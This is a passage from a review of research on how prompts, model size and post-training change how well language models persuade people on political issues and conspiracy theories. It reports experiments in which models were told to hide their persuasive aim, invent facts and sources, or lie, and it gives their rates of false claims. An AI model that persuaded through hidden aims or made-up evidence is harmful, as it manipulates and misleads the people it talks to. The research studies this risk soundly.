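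Argyle and colleagues cite two teams that found significant benefits from personal data, a more favorable result than in the microtargeting experiments above. Salvi and colleagues (2024), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of large language models*, had participants debate either another person or GPT-4, and gave some opponents basic personal data about the participants. When GPT-4 had the data, participants had about 80% higher odds of moving toward their opponent's view than when they debated a human without it. Without the data, GPT-4's advantage over humans was smaller and not significant.

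Those two results compare GPT-4 with human debaters. One being significant and the other nonsignificant doesn't establish that GPT-4 was more persuasive with the data than without it. The finding still points toward a benefit, and it comes from debates, where a model has several turns to use the data. Hackenburg and Margetts had themselves suggested that personalization might matter more in conversation than in a static message.

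*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz et al., 2024) reported four studies with about 1,800 people. ChatGPT wrote messages for people with particular personality traits, political ideologies or moral values, and readers found messages that matched their own profile more persuasive than those that did not. A short prompt naming the trait was enough to produce this effect. Much of the evidence consists of readers' ratings of the messages, which are only a proxy for persuasion. The studies targeted psychological traits, while Hackenburg and Margetts used the demographic and political facts that a campaign can find in a voter file. A person's openness to experience may predict which advertisement will appeal to them better than their age or occupation does.

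The disagreement could thus come from the kind of data, the format or the measure, and no experiment from the period varied all three. In the conspiracy dialogues, the prompt contained each person's own reasons for holding the belief. These may be more useful than demographic facts, because a persuader can see from them which claims to answer instead of having to guess. But Costello, Pennycook and Rand did not run a version without the reasons, so their study doesn't show how much this information contributed. In any conversation, people also supply some of it themselves as they reply. The much larger British study of 2025 found a benefit from personalization that was too small for most of these experiments to have detected.

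To separate the effect of personal data from the effect of instructions to tailor, a researcher has to change one at a time. Hackenburg and Margetts came close with their wrong-attribute group, which kept the same instructions but used inaccurate data. Correct data beat wrong data by 1.7 points on average, which was not statistically significant. Their main comparison, like that of Argyle and colleagues, added personal data and new instructions together. If the data helped a little and the instruction to tailor made the messages slightly stilted, the two effects could cancel out and the experiment would show no difference.

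### Why these results do not show a decline from GPT-3

Comparing these experiments with the GPT-3 studies does not show that prompts stopped mattering around 2023. To show a decline, researchers would have to measure how much a prompt adds to persuasion on both an older and a newer model, and these experiments measured at most one of those gains. Nobody had tested partisan role-play on GPT-3 and measured opinions afterward. If role-play would have added nothing to GPT-3 either, the zero gain for GPT-4 is not a decline.

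That is a realistic possibility, because some of these strategies have a mixed record without AI. Earlier studies of political microtargeting by human campaigns found either no benefit or a benefit on only some issues. A prompt that asks for a weak strategy should produce a weak result with any model. The little evidence on tailoring to personality suggests that its effect has not declined with newer models. In Simchon and colleagues' advertisements, matching the reader's personality appeared to matter more when ChatGPT wrote the text than when GPT-3 did, although the prompt had also changed.

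The GPT-4 experiments also tested roles, tactics and personal data, but not the worked examples that seemed to help GPT-3. A fair comparison would give both models the same plain and engineered prompts and show the results to people from the same population. It would also have to be large. Even if the experiment on each model were as precise as the pooled role-play result, the comparison could reliably detect only a fall of about 3 points or more in the gain from prompt engineering.

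## 2024: comparisons across many models, and why plain requests began to suffice

In the spring of 2024, two research teams compared the persuasiveness of many models. One gave four different prompts to five models, and the other gave nearly identical plain prompts to 24. Neither reported that changing the prompt made a model more persuasive, but the second study offers a plausible reason why a plain request was enough for most models by then.

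### Four prompts for five Claude models

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* by Durmus, Lovitt and colleagues in April 2024. The team chose 28 subjects on which they expected few people to have firm views, such as ethical rules for space exploration, and wrote one claim on each side. Five Claude models then wrote arguments of about 250 words for these 56 claims, using four prompts:

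| Prompt | What it asked for |
|---|---|
| Compelling case | An argument to convince someone undecided, skeptical or opposed |
| Role-playing expert | An expert persuader's mix of emotion, logic and credibility |
| Logical reasoning | An argument that justifies the position with convincing logic |
| Deceptive | A maximally convincing argument, with freedom to invent facts and sources |

The first is close to a plain prompt, and the others are engineered.

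Each reader rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it, and rated it again. The persuasiveness score is the average change in rating. No control group rated the same claims twice without reading an argument. Instead, the team showed people arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and found almost no change. This is a weak check, because readers may feel pressure to change their rating on an open question but not on a physical fact. Any such pressure should inflate all scores about equally, so it matters less for comparing models or prompts.

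Averaged over the four prompts, newer models were more persuasive. Among the small models, Claude 3 Haiku beat Claude Instant 1.2. Among the large ones, Claude 3 Opus beat Claude 2, which beat Claude 1.3. Opus did not differ significantly from human writers, who were competing for a bonus but had no particular expertise in persuasion.

The deceptive prompt was the most persuasive overall, and logic and evidence worked better than rhetoric and emotion. The advantage of evidence fits the conspiracy dialogues with GPT-4, which stopped working when the prompt ruled out counterevidence. Durmus and colleagues also write that prompts worked differently across models. They support this with a chart of scores by model and prompt, but they give no figures for individual prompts and no test of the differences. They also don't report whether the differences between prompts are smaller in newer models.

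The team released its ratings, but there may be too few to settle the question. With 56 claims and three readers per argument, each combination of model and prompt has about 168 ratings, which fits the total of 3,939 that *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) gives for the dataset. If readers' changes had a standard deviation of one scale point, the best and worst of four equally good prompts would appear about 0.16 points apart by chance. Two prompts for the same model would have to differ by about 0.3 points for the study to detect the difference reliably. Most readers moved by one point or not at all, so 0.3 points would be a large share of the average effect. A change in the spread between prompts from one model generation to the next would be even harder to detect.

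### Twenty-four models and a plain request

In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how a model's persuasiveness changes with its size, measured by the number of parameters (the numerical values it learns in training). They used 22 openly available models with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters, along with GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, whose sizes are not public. The 22 open models had been trained only to predict text, so the researchers trained them all on the same 10,000 examples of instructions and good responses.

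Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words for each of ten positions on American policy, for a total of 720 messages. The researchers used three plain prompts with slightly different wording ("Write an argument", "Craft a persuasive message", "Generate a persuasive message") so that the results would not depend on one phrase. In April and May 2024, 25,982 American adults rated their support for a position from 0 to 100, either after reading one message or without reading any.

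A model of average size, about 38 billion parameters, moved opinion by 5.77 points. Larger models did better, but with diminishing returns. Each doubling of size added about 0.9 points (1.26 points per unit of the natural logarithm of size), so going from 7 to 14 billion parameters adds as much as going from 150 to 300 billion. An alternative curve that fit somewhat better flattens out sooner. On that curve, a model with 3 trillion parameters would beat one with 300 billion by less than a point.

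Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion, yet its output often strayed from a simple request. Size alone therefore can't explain why plain prompts began to work. Training models to follow instructions is a likely reason, although the newer models also differed from GPT-3 in their training text.

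That training took few resources. In a pilot with 2,325 people, Hackenburg and colleagues trained three versions of Llama-2-7B, a model from Meta, each on 10,000 examples from a different public dataset. All three were about as persuasive as Meta's own instruction-trained version, which had taken far more resources to train. The pilot didn't include a version without instruction training, so it doesn't show how much the training increased persuasiveness.

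The study also shows that testing a prompt properly takes many messages as well as many readers, because chance differences between messages can easily affect a comparison. After the researchers accounted for the model and the issue, the effects of individual messages still had a standard deviation of 3.4 points, compared with about 1 point for models of the same size. If two prompts each produced ten messages, the variation between messages alone would give the difference between the prompts a standard error of about 1.5 points, no matter how many people read them.

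### Adjusting for task completion

Hackenburg and colleagues then looked for reasons larger models did better. Each message got one point for being legible, one for being on the assigned topic, and one for arguing for the assigned side. The total, from 0 to 3, is the task completion score. GPT-4 did the scoring, after its judgments matched those of human raters 96% of the time in a sample of 200 messages.

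Models with an average score of 2 or less had no detectable persuasive effect, and persuasion rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. Message length, variety of vocabulary, readability, moral language and emotional language did not significantly predict which models persuaded more. The researchers then tested whether task completion could account for the advantage of size:

1. They estimated each message's persuasive effect by comparing its readers with the control group for the same issue.
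2. They fitted an equation relating these effects to the logarithm of model size. The slope was the 1.26 points above.
3. They added the model's task completion score to the equation, which became *E* = *a* + *b* ln(size) + *dT*, where *T* is the score. The slope *b* now describes how persuasion changes with size among models that complete the task equally well.
4. They compared the new slope with the old one. It had shrunk toward zero and was no longer significant, while task completion still predicted persuasion.

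One would expect this if task completion were a mediator, meaning a step through which size has its effect. Larger models would stay on topic more reliably, which would make them more persuasive. Among models that stay on topic equally well, size would then no longer predict persuasiveness.

But the slope could shrink for other reasons. Larger models probably also contain more information about public policy. If this information is what persuades people, and models with more of it also stay on topic more often, task completion would stand in for it in the equation. Adding task completion would then reduce the slope for size even if it had little effect of its own. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their score may simply be correlated with a mediator they did not measure. They randomly assigned readers to messages, which makes the estimates of persuasion trustworthy, but they could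 not randomly assign sizes or task completion scores to models.

The study also included only 24 models, and task completion rose with model size, so the two are hard to separate statistically. Hackenburg and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance. They wrote in the preprint that task completion "appears to account for" the advantage of larger models, but in the published version they wrote more cautiously that coherence and consistency "may mediate" it.

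A better test would vary task completion within one model, for example by repairing a random half of the failed messages before anyone read them. The GPT-3 propaganda experiment came close to this when a person screened out the two failed articles, but it doesn't show that such failures explain the whole difference between small and large models.

Even if they do, task completion can't explain differences among the best models, because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus already had perfect scores on it. The two versions of GPT-4o that differed by 3.5 points in the British experiments could presumably both stay on topic, so the newer one must have had some other advantage.

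### Why prompt gains might shrink

If task completion matters as much as these results suggest, it could explain why a careful prompt helped GPT-3 more than its successors. Suppose that a message that fails at the task persuades nobody. The persuasive effect is then

*E* = *s* × *q*,

where *s* is the share of messages that complete the task and *q* is the average effect of those that do. An engineered prompt that only keeps the model on task raises *s* and leaves *q* alone, so the prompt gain is

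*G* = (*s* with the engineered prompt − *s* with the plain prompt) × *q*.

In a hypothetical example, an older model completes the task half the time with a plain prompt and 80% of the time with an engineered one. If a completed message moves opinion by 6 points, the engineered prompt adds 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 points on average. A newer model that always completes the task gains nothing from the engineered prompt, even though it is more persuasive than the older model with either prompt.

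Later models usually try to persuade when asked. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, a study from the research organization FAR.AI, reports that every model tested did so when the topic was benign. The main exception is refusal. Claude 4 Opus attempted persuasion in only about 30% of cases on the most ethically fraught topics, where a prompt that got the model to cooperate could still produce a large gain. But refusal is rarer in ordinary political debate. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that in August 2025, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus nearly always attempted persuasion on subjects that were merely controversial.

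This argument applies only to prompts that helped by improving task completion. The 24-model study can't show how much of the benefit of prompting came from that, because it used only plain prompts. Hackenburg and colleagues left more advanced prompts to future research and noted that these might raise persuasion above the levels they measured.

### Why prompts might matter more

Better instruction-following could also make prompts more important. A model that barely follows instructions will argue in much the same way whether the prompt asks for statistics, stories or flattery. If it follows them closely, it will fully carry out whatever strategy the prompt gives it, so the prompt would change *q* in the equation above, for better or worse. For example, models given the information prompt make more factual claims.

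Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024), in *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, provide some evidence on how closely different models follow an instruction to be more persuasive. They collected 2,697 pairs of short texts, each an original and a model's rewrite, and asked people which text in each pair used more persuasive language and by how much. They then trained a scoring model on these judgments and used it to compare five models' rewrites of the same new headlines, excerpts and remarks.

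When the prompt asked for a more persuasive version, Mistral 7B, the smallest model, increased persuasive language significantly less than GPT-4, Llama 3 70B, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, which did not differ significantly from one another. This looks like a size threshold, with no sign that responsiveness keeps growing above it. But only one model fell below the threshold, so something other than size could explain the difference.

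When the prompt asked for less persuasive language, however, Llama 3 reduced it more than any other model, including Llama 2, which has the same number of parameters. A newer model can therefore respond more strongly to an instruction without being larger. Llama 3's rewrites also contained much more persuasive language when the system prompt gave it the role of a tabloid journalist rather than a journalist for a scientific magazine, even if the request was only to paraphrase.

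However, Pauli and colleagues measured how persuasive the language was and did not test whether it changed anyone's mind. Their system prompt described the model as a rhetorician who uses emotional appeals, loaded language and exaggeration, and their guide for human raters listed similar techniques as signs of persuasion. Durmus and colleagues had found rhetoric and emotion less effective than logic and evidence. A model that follows the rhetorician prompt more faithfully could therefore score higher on persuasive language but persuade fewer readers.

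A report on a different kind of task also suggests that better instruction-following has drawbacks. According to Search Engine Journal's summary of the preprint *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, the models most thoroughly trained to follow instructions improved most in tone and safety when given an expert role, but also lost the most factual accuracy.

Both mechanisms can operate at once. Suppose the older model in the invented example completes the task 80% of the time with any engineered prompt, but follows the prompt's strategy only halfway. The newer model always completes the task and follows the strategy fully. When fully followed, a good strategy adds 2 points to the 6-point effect of a completed message, and a bad one subtracts 3.

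| Invented model | Plain prompt | Good strategy | Bad strategy | Prompt spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 0.5 × 6 = 3.0 | 0.8 × 7 = 5.6 | 0.8 × 4.5 = 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Newer | 6.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

The spread in effects across prompts almost doubles from the older model to the newer one, even though the gain from the good strategy falls from 2.6 to 2 points. The bad strategy slightly helps the older model, because the longer prompt keeps it on task, but halves the newer model's persuasive effect. Anyone who tested only the good strategy would wrongly conclude that prompts matter less for the newer model.

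A series of reports from the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania found a partly similar pattern in question answering rather than persuasion. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, found that replacing "please" with "I order you" changed GPT-4o's accuracy on single questions by up to 60 percentage points in either direction, but made little difference on average. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025), they found that telling models to think step by step, rather than answer directly, improved average scores by up to 13.5% in models without built-in reasoning and changed them by between −3.3% and 3.1% in the three models with it. A third report, summarized in Wharton Generative AI Labs' *Research and Insights*, found no significant overall benefit from offering models tips or threatening them. Basil,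 Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Playing Pretend*, gave six models expert roles and found no reliable gain in accuracy, while roles such as a toddler often reduced it. Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton that such roles matter "less today" than people assumed when language models first appeared, though the experiment included no early models. He added that roles are still useful for other kinds of work. They can change a response's tone, which may affect whether a reader is persuaded even though it doesn't affect a multiple-choice score.

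## 2025: the largest test, on GPT-4o and its contemporaries, finds that prompts matter

To test whether an engineered prompt still helps a competent model, Hackenburg and colleagues gave a wide range of models the same eight prompts in their British experiments. The information prompt was 27% more persuasive than the plain one, but two other engineered prompts were less persuasive than the plain one.

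### Eight prompts, drawn at random

The three experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025 and covered 19 models and 707 political positions. In total, 42,357 people took part, many of them more than once, which brings the participant count to 76,977. In the first experiment, people chatted with one of 13 models, ranging from one with half a billion parameters to the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Most then had a second chat, always with GPT-4o. The second experiment used two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 along with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The third used two versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 beta.

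Every prompt opened with the same instructions, which named the position to argue for and told the model to hide its aim. The plain prompt added only a request to be as persuasive as possible. Each engineered prompt added a paragraph that cast the model as a canvasser with a particular specialty and listed techniques to use. The table gives each engineered prompt's gain over the plain prompt, averaged across the experiments.

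| Prompt | Strategy | Prompt gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Lead with new facts, studies and expert opinion | +2.29 |
| Mixture | Choose freely among the other six strategies | +1.37 |
| Debate | Combine many kinds of argument and rebut objections | +1.26 |
| Norms | Show that other people hold the position | +0.04 |
| Storytelling | Tell stories about people's experiences | −0.02 |
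| Moral reframing | Tie the position to the user's moral values | −0.78 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the user's views before arguing | −1.53 |

The margin of error on each figure is just under half a point. The first three prompts therefore reliably beat the plain prompt, the last two reliably did worse, and the two in the middle made no detectable difference. Measured against the control group, the information prompt moved opinion by 10.60 points and the plain prompt by 8.34. (Those figures differ by 2.26 points, not 2.29, because the researchers averaged each comparison over the experiments separately.)

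The engineered prompts are all longer than the plain one and all assign a role, but the norms and storytelling prompts produced no gain. The information prompt's gain therefore came from its advice about information, not from its length or role, unless the other two strategies did harm that happened to cancel a benefit from the role.

The mixture prompt combines the full advice of the information prompt with the other strategies and an instruction to use whichever is most persuasive. It did 0.9 points worse than the information prompt, although a model that chose the best strategy would have stuck to information and matched it. The plain prompt also left the choice to the model, and in the second chats of the first experiment GPT-4o made only 1.6 fact-checkable claims per conversation, compared with 8.0 under the information prompt. These models were apparently better at carrying out a strategy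 than at choosing one, so a prompt that specified the strategy could still help.

The models seem to have carried out their assigned strategies. GPT-4o graded 1,000 of the conversations for how strongly each strategy appeared, and the assigned strategy scored highest under every prompt. The researchers warn that they did not check these grades against human judgment.

The experiments also tested personalization, the other kind of prompt engineering, which gives the model information about the user. In a random half of the first experiment's conversations, the prompt included the user's opening rating and their written reasons for it. In the second chats, personalization raised GPT-4o's persuasive effect by 0.62 points, about a quarter of what the information prompt added in the same conversations. Across all three experiments and several methods of personalization, the average benefit was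 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64).

### No sign of a decline within the study

The information prompt increased persuasion at least as much in the later experiments, which used more advanced models, as in the earlier ones. If newer models needed less help from a prompt, the increase should have been smaller.

| Experiment | Models | Gain from information prompt (95% interval) | Best prompt minus worst |
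|---|---|---|---|
| First, first chat | 13, many of them small | 1.41 (0.47 to 2.36) | 3.5 |
| First, second chat | GPT-4o, August 2024 | 2.65 (1.87 to 3.43) | 3.3 |
| Second | Llama 3.1, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 | 2.05 (1.02 to 3.09) | 2.8 |
| Third | Two versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Grok 3 | 2.81 (1.89 to 3.74) | 6.3 |

The gain from prompting was smallest in the chats that included many small models and largest in the experiment with only leading commercial ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect if prompts mainly helped weak models. But the four estimates are close enough that the true gain could be about 2.3 points in all of them, and the first set of chats used only ten issues, while the others used about 700. The results are therefore evidence that the gain doesn't shrink as models improve, but only weak evidence that it grows.

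The last column shows the prompt spread, which was roughly twice as wide in the third experiment as in the others. Most of the widening came from deep canvassing, which did 3.5 points worse than the plain prompt in that experiment but only 0.7 to 1.5 points worse in the others. That change is too large to attribute to chance. Newer models may follow instructions more closely, so that a prompt telling them to listen first makes them hold back arguments they would otherwise have used. Alternatively, these models may be so persuasive with a plain prompt that a poor strategy can do more damage. The published tables don't break the deep canvassing result down by model, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

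For the information prompt, the researchers do give results by model. The comparison is with the average of the other seven prompts, however, and not with the plain prompt alone. These are the persuasive effects in the third experiment, in points:

| Model | Other seven prompts | Information prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 8.5 | 10.4 | 1.9 |
| Grok 3 beta | 9.0 | 11.8 | 2.8 |
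| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 11.8 | 15.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 | 15.5 | 5.0 |

The oldest model, the August version of GPT-4o, benefited least from the information prompt in both points and percentages. The prompt raised its persuasive effect by 22%, compared with 30% to 48% for the other three models. GPT-4.5 clearly benefited more than the oldest model, by 3.15 points. Grok 3 benefited by 0.95 points more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The March version of GPT-4o benefited by 1.71 points more. The paper describes this difference as significant, but the table in its supplement gives a p-value of 0.056, just above the usual threshold. The difference falls to 1.36 points (p = 0.12) in an alternative analysis that fills in missing final ratings with people's opening ratings.

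In the second experiment, GPT-4.5 again seemed to benefit more than GPT-4o, by 2.53 points, but the difference was not significant. That experiment had far fewer conversations with each of these models.

These comparisons show that a prompt's effect depended on the model, but they may exaggerate how much the information prompt helped each model. In the third experiment, the other seven prompts did about 0.6 points worse on average than the plain prompt alone, because deep canvassing and moral reframing pulled their average down. If those two strategies did especially badly on GPT-4.5, for example, part of its 5-point difference would come from their poor results. The only gain measured directly against the plain prompt for a single model is GPT-4o's 2.65 points in the second chats of the first experiment.

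The four models in the table also came out within about seven months of each other. A trend over so short a period could easily reverse, and later in 2025 Chen and colleagues found no average gain from the information prompt in newer models.

### Why the information prompt worked

Hackenburg and colleagues explain the result by information density. They used GPT-4o to extract every fact-checkable claim, 466,769 in all, from the models' messages. Two professional fact-checkers then counted the claims in 198 messages, and their average counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87.

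Across the prompts, each additional claim per conversation went with about 0.30 points more persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). Claims and persuasion had an average correlation of 0.77, though the interval around that figure runs from 0.09 to 0.99. The third experiment shows both the pattern and its exceptions:

| Prompt | Claims per conversation | Prompt gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 21.8 | +2.8 |
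| Debate | 12.8 | +1.2 |
| Mixture | 12.4 | +1.9 |
| Norms | 12.0 | −0.9 |
| Storytelling | 6.9 | −0.8 |
| Plain | 4.3 | 0 |
| Deep canvassing | 2.4 | −3.5 |
| Moral reframing | 2.1 | −1.8 |

The prompt that produced the most claims was the most persuasive, and the two that produced the fewest were the least persuasive. But the norms prompt was 2 points less persuasive than the debate prompt despite producing nearly as many claims, and slightly less persuasive than the plain prompt despite producing almost three times as many. The norms prompt asks for statistics on local support and endorsements by respected figures, so many of its claims were probably about who agrees with the position. People seem to respond more to evidence about the policy itself.

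Each extra claim also seems to add less persuasion as the number of claims grows. At 0.30 points per claim, the 17.5 claims that the information prompt added in the third experiment should have raised persuasion by 5.2 points, but the gain was 2.8. For the second chats of the first experiment, the same calculation predicts a gain of 1.9 points, but the actual gain was 2.65.

Counting claims may therefore be a rough way to measure something else, such as how much people learn. After each conversation, people rated how much they agreed that they had learned a lot. Across prompts, these ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with persuasion, at least as strong as that for the number of claims. Here too the direction of cause is uncertain, because someone who has just changed their mind may infer that they learned something.

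The evidence that information drives persuasion has the same weakness as the evidence about task completion. The researchers randomly assigned prompts but not the number of claims, and a prompt that adds claims also changes other features of the conversation. They estimate that information density accounts for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all their conditions, and 75% across the commercial models alone. Even if those figures are right, other causes could also contribute, particularly among the openly available models.

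### The cost in accuracy

The information prompt also made the models less accurate. A version of GPT-4o with web search scored each claim from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. By that standard, 81% of claims were accurate overall. In the third experiment, the information prompt raised the number of claims and lowered the accurate share for all four models:

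| Model | Claims, other prompts | Claims, information prompt | Accurate, other prompts | Accurate, information prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 2.9 | 10.9 | 90% | 84% |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 | 22.3 | 82% | 72% |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 9.4 | 27.8 | 78% | 62% |
| Grok 3 beta | 13.0 | 35.3 | 73% | 45% |

Grok 3 made more claims than any other model under the information prompt, and more than half of them were inaccurate. But it was less persuasive than GPT-4.5 and the March version of GPT-4o, which again suggests that persuasiveness doesn't depend only on the number of claims.

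The falsehoods themselves do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. In the second experiment, the researchers explicitly told the largest Llama model to make up evidence where that would help. Its claims became 2.5 percentage points less accurate, and its persuasive effect was 0.7 points lower than under the ordinary information prompt, a difference within chance. Accuracy fell so little, however, that this was a weak test of whether lying helps.

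When the researchers compared conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were never significantly more persuasive, and in two of the four sets of conversations they were significantly less persuasive. Inaccuracy was therefore probably a side effect of asking for so many facts, since a model can run out of solid evidence for a position before the conversation ends.

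### Post-training against prompting

The two versions of GPT-4o differ in post-training, so the difference in their persuasiveness can be compared with the gain from a better prompt. Averaged over all eight prompts, the March 2025 version moved opinion by 11.76 points and the August 2024 version by 8.62. Hackenburg and colleagues emphasize a difference of 3.50 points, but that figure also includes conversations in which a second model helped choose the replies. Without those conversations, the difference is 3.15 points, still larger than the information prompt's average gain.

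A campaign using the August version would have reached 10.4 points by adding the information prompt, and 11.8 by switching to the March version without that prompt. The March version argued with more facts by default. Under the other seven prompts, it made 9.4 claims per conversation, nearly as many as the August version made when told to focus on information.

The new version seems to do by default what the older one needed a prompt to do. But the information prompt still tripled the number of claims the new version made and raised its persuasive effect to 15.4 points.

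The researchers also tried post-training of their own. The more successful method used a reward model, which is a model trained to score another model's output. It worked in three steps:

1. The researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment to predict, from a conversation so far, how persuasive it would prove by the end.
2. At each turn of a new conversation, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies.
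3. The reward model scored the candidates, and the software sent the participant the one with the highest score.

For the two Llama models, this raised the persuasive effect by an average of 2.3 points, about as much as the information prompt did across the study. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, rose from 5.9 to 9.0 points, roughly matching the August version of GPT-4o. The commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average. The researchers suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which gives the reward model less to choose from. A second method, which trained the Llama models to imitate the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, produced no detectable gain.

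According to the paper's abstract, post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51% and prompting by as much as 27%, but these figures are not directly comparable. The 51% matches the reward model's gain on the small Llama model alone, while the 27% is the information prompt's average gain over the whole study. On the commercial models, the reward model added about 6%, and the information prompt added much more without any training or extra replies.

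The methods can be combined, because the reward model only chose among replies written under the same prompt. To estimate how persuasive the best combination would be, the researchers used machine learning to pick the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, based on their model, prompt, post-training and personalization. They predicted each conversation's effect without using its own outcome, since selecting conversations by their results would have inflated the estimate. The selected conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among people who had initially disagreed with the position, the figures were 26.1 and 15.2. The models made an average of 22.5 claims in each selected conversation, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

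### What a restrictive prompt can show

Some prompts change persuasion by restricting the arguments a model can use. Costello and colleagues tested one with GPT-4o in their 2026 experiments on conspiracy theories. In one experiment, with 814 people, the prompt allowed the model to lie. In another, with 818, the prompt told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments and to aim for accuracy as well as persuasion. In both, GPT-4o argued for the theory with some participants and against it with others. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100, and the share of claims that an automated fact-check rated clearly false.

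| Prompt | Change when arguing for | Change when arguing against | False claims, for | False claims, against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying allowed | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Truth required | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

The truthfulness instruction reduced GPT-4o's ability to promote conspiracy theories by more than half. It had no significant effect on the model's ability to argue against them, although these samples are too small to rule out a loss of several points. The difference makes sense because the fact-check rated 91% of the participants' theories as false, and avoiding false claims does little to weaken the case against a false theory.

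The researchers recruited separately for the two experiments, so people were not randomly assigned between the two prompts. Still, the drop from 11.9 to 4.6 points is too large to be sampling error, and the experiments otherwise used the same model and procedure. Because one prompt allowed GPT-4o to lie and the other required it to tell the truth, the comparison doesn't show what it would have done under a prompt that mentioned neither.

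These results complicate the information-density explanation. Conversations contained about as many relevant factual claims with the truthfulness instruction (12.0 on average) as without it (12.6), counting both sides of the argument together. The kind of claim the model could make seems to have mattered more here than the number of claims. In the British experiments, letting the model invent evidence did not make it detectably more persuasive, probably because most positions on taxes, schools or policing are supported by some real evidence.

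When a restrictive prompt makes a model less persuasive, this shows that the prompt can change the outcome, and it can help to identify what the model relies on to persuade. But it isn't evidence of a prompt gain. If a model already uses all the facts that help, a ban on facts will make it less persuasive, yet an information prompt will add nothing.

Making a model less persuasive is also much easier than making it more persuasive. A prompt that told it to discuss only the weather would remove the whole effect, but that wouldn't show that persuasion requires a skilled prompt writer. For GPT-4o, the evidence that an engineered prompt helps comes from the British experiments, where the information prompt was more persuasive than a plain one.

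### Does wording matter less with GPT-4o than with older models?

The British experiments compared several strategies but tested only one wording of each. Hackenburg and colleagues note that language models "can be sensitive to minor changes to input prompts", and they give this as one reason for using several prompts. An information prompt with the same advice in different words might have gained 1 point or 4. The study therefore shows that asking GPT-4o for facts mattered, but not how much the wording of that request mattered.

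The second British experiment gave the same prompts to GPT-3.5 and the August version of GPT-4o, so it could in principle show whether GPT-4o depends less on its prompt than GPT-3.5 does. Averaged over the eight prompts, the two models were equally persuasive, at about 8.5 points each. But the supplement gives separate results for the information prompt only for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, so readers can't tell whether GPT-3.5 gained more or less from that prompt than GPT-4o did.

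Even that breakdown would give only a rough answer, because about 1,350 people talked to each of these models and only about one in eight of them got the information prompt. Judging by the precision of the comparison between GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o in the same experiment, the prompt's benefit would have to differ by nearly 5 points between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o for the experiment to detect the difference reliably. That is twice the prompt's average benefit.

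## Late 2025 and 2026: the same prompt on newer models

The newest models in the British experiments came out in February and March 2025. Later that year, Chen and colleagues gave the same information prompt to seven models released between April and November, and found no average gain over a plain prompt. The information prompt made OpenAI's models clearly less persuasive, but it seems to have made most of the others somewhat more persuasive.

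### Two American experiments

The first experiment, in August 2025, recruited 12,988 Americans and covered two policies. The models always argued for letting immigrants who are in the country illegally pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents, and against raising the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour, whatever the participant thought. Software randomly assigned each person to a control group or to a chat with one of four models, and also chose the prompt at random.

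The second experiment, in November 2025, had 6,157 participants and covered both sides of each issue. The model argued against each participant's initial view. The experiment tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and GPT-5, and retested Grok 4.

In both experiments the typical chat lasted seven turns, and the models wrote roughly ten times as many words as the participants. A model refused to argue the assigned side in only one conversation, so refusals can't explain any difference between the prompts.

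The models were persuasive under both prompts. In August they raised support for the tuition policy by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 points for a real campaign video. The next table compares the prompts, averaged over the models. Each figure is the percentage-point difference from the control group in the share of people who took the model's side.

| Experiment and issue | Plain prompt | Information prompt | Prompt gain |
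|---|---|---|---|
| August, tuition | 21.0 | 19.6 | −1.4 |
| August, minimum wage | 13.3 | 13.9 | +0.6 |
| November, tuition | 18.4 | 15.8 | −2.6 |
| November, minimum wage | 13.7 | 14.0 | +0.3 |

The average of the four gains, weighted by precision, is −0.4 points, with a 95% interval of about −2.0 to 1.1. The plain prompt's effect averaged about 16 points, so a 27% gain, as in the British experiments, would have been more than 4 points. That is far outside the interval, so the difference between the two studies is unlikely to be due to chance.

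### How sure the differences between models are

Chen and colleagues report each model's effect under each prompt, with its standard error (the typical size of its random error). They don't report a direct test of the difference between the prompts, but readers can approximate one. If two estimates are independent, the standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.

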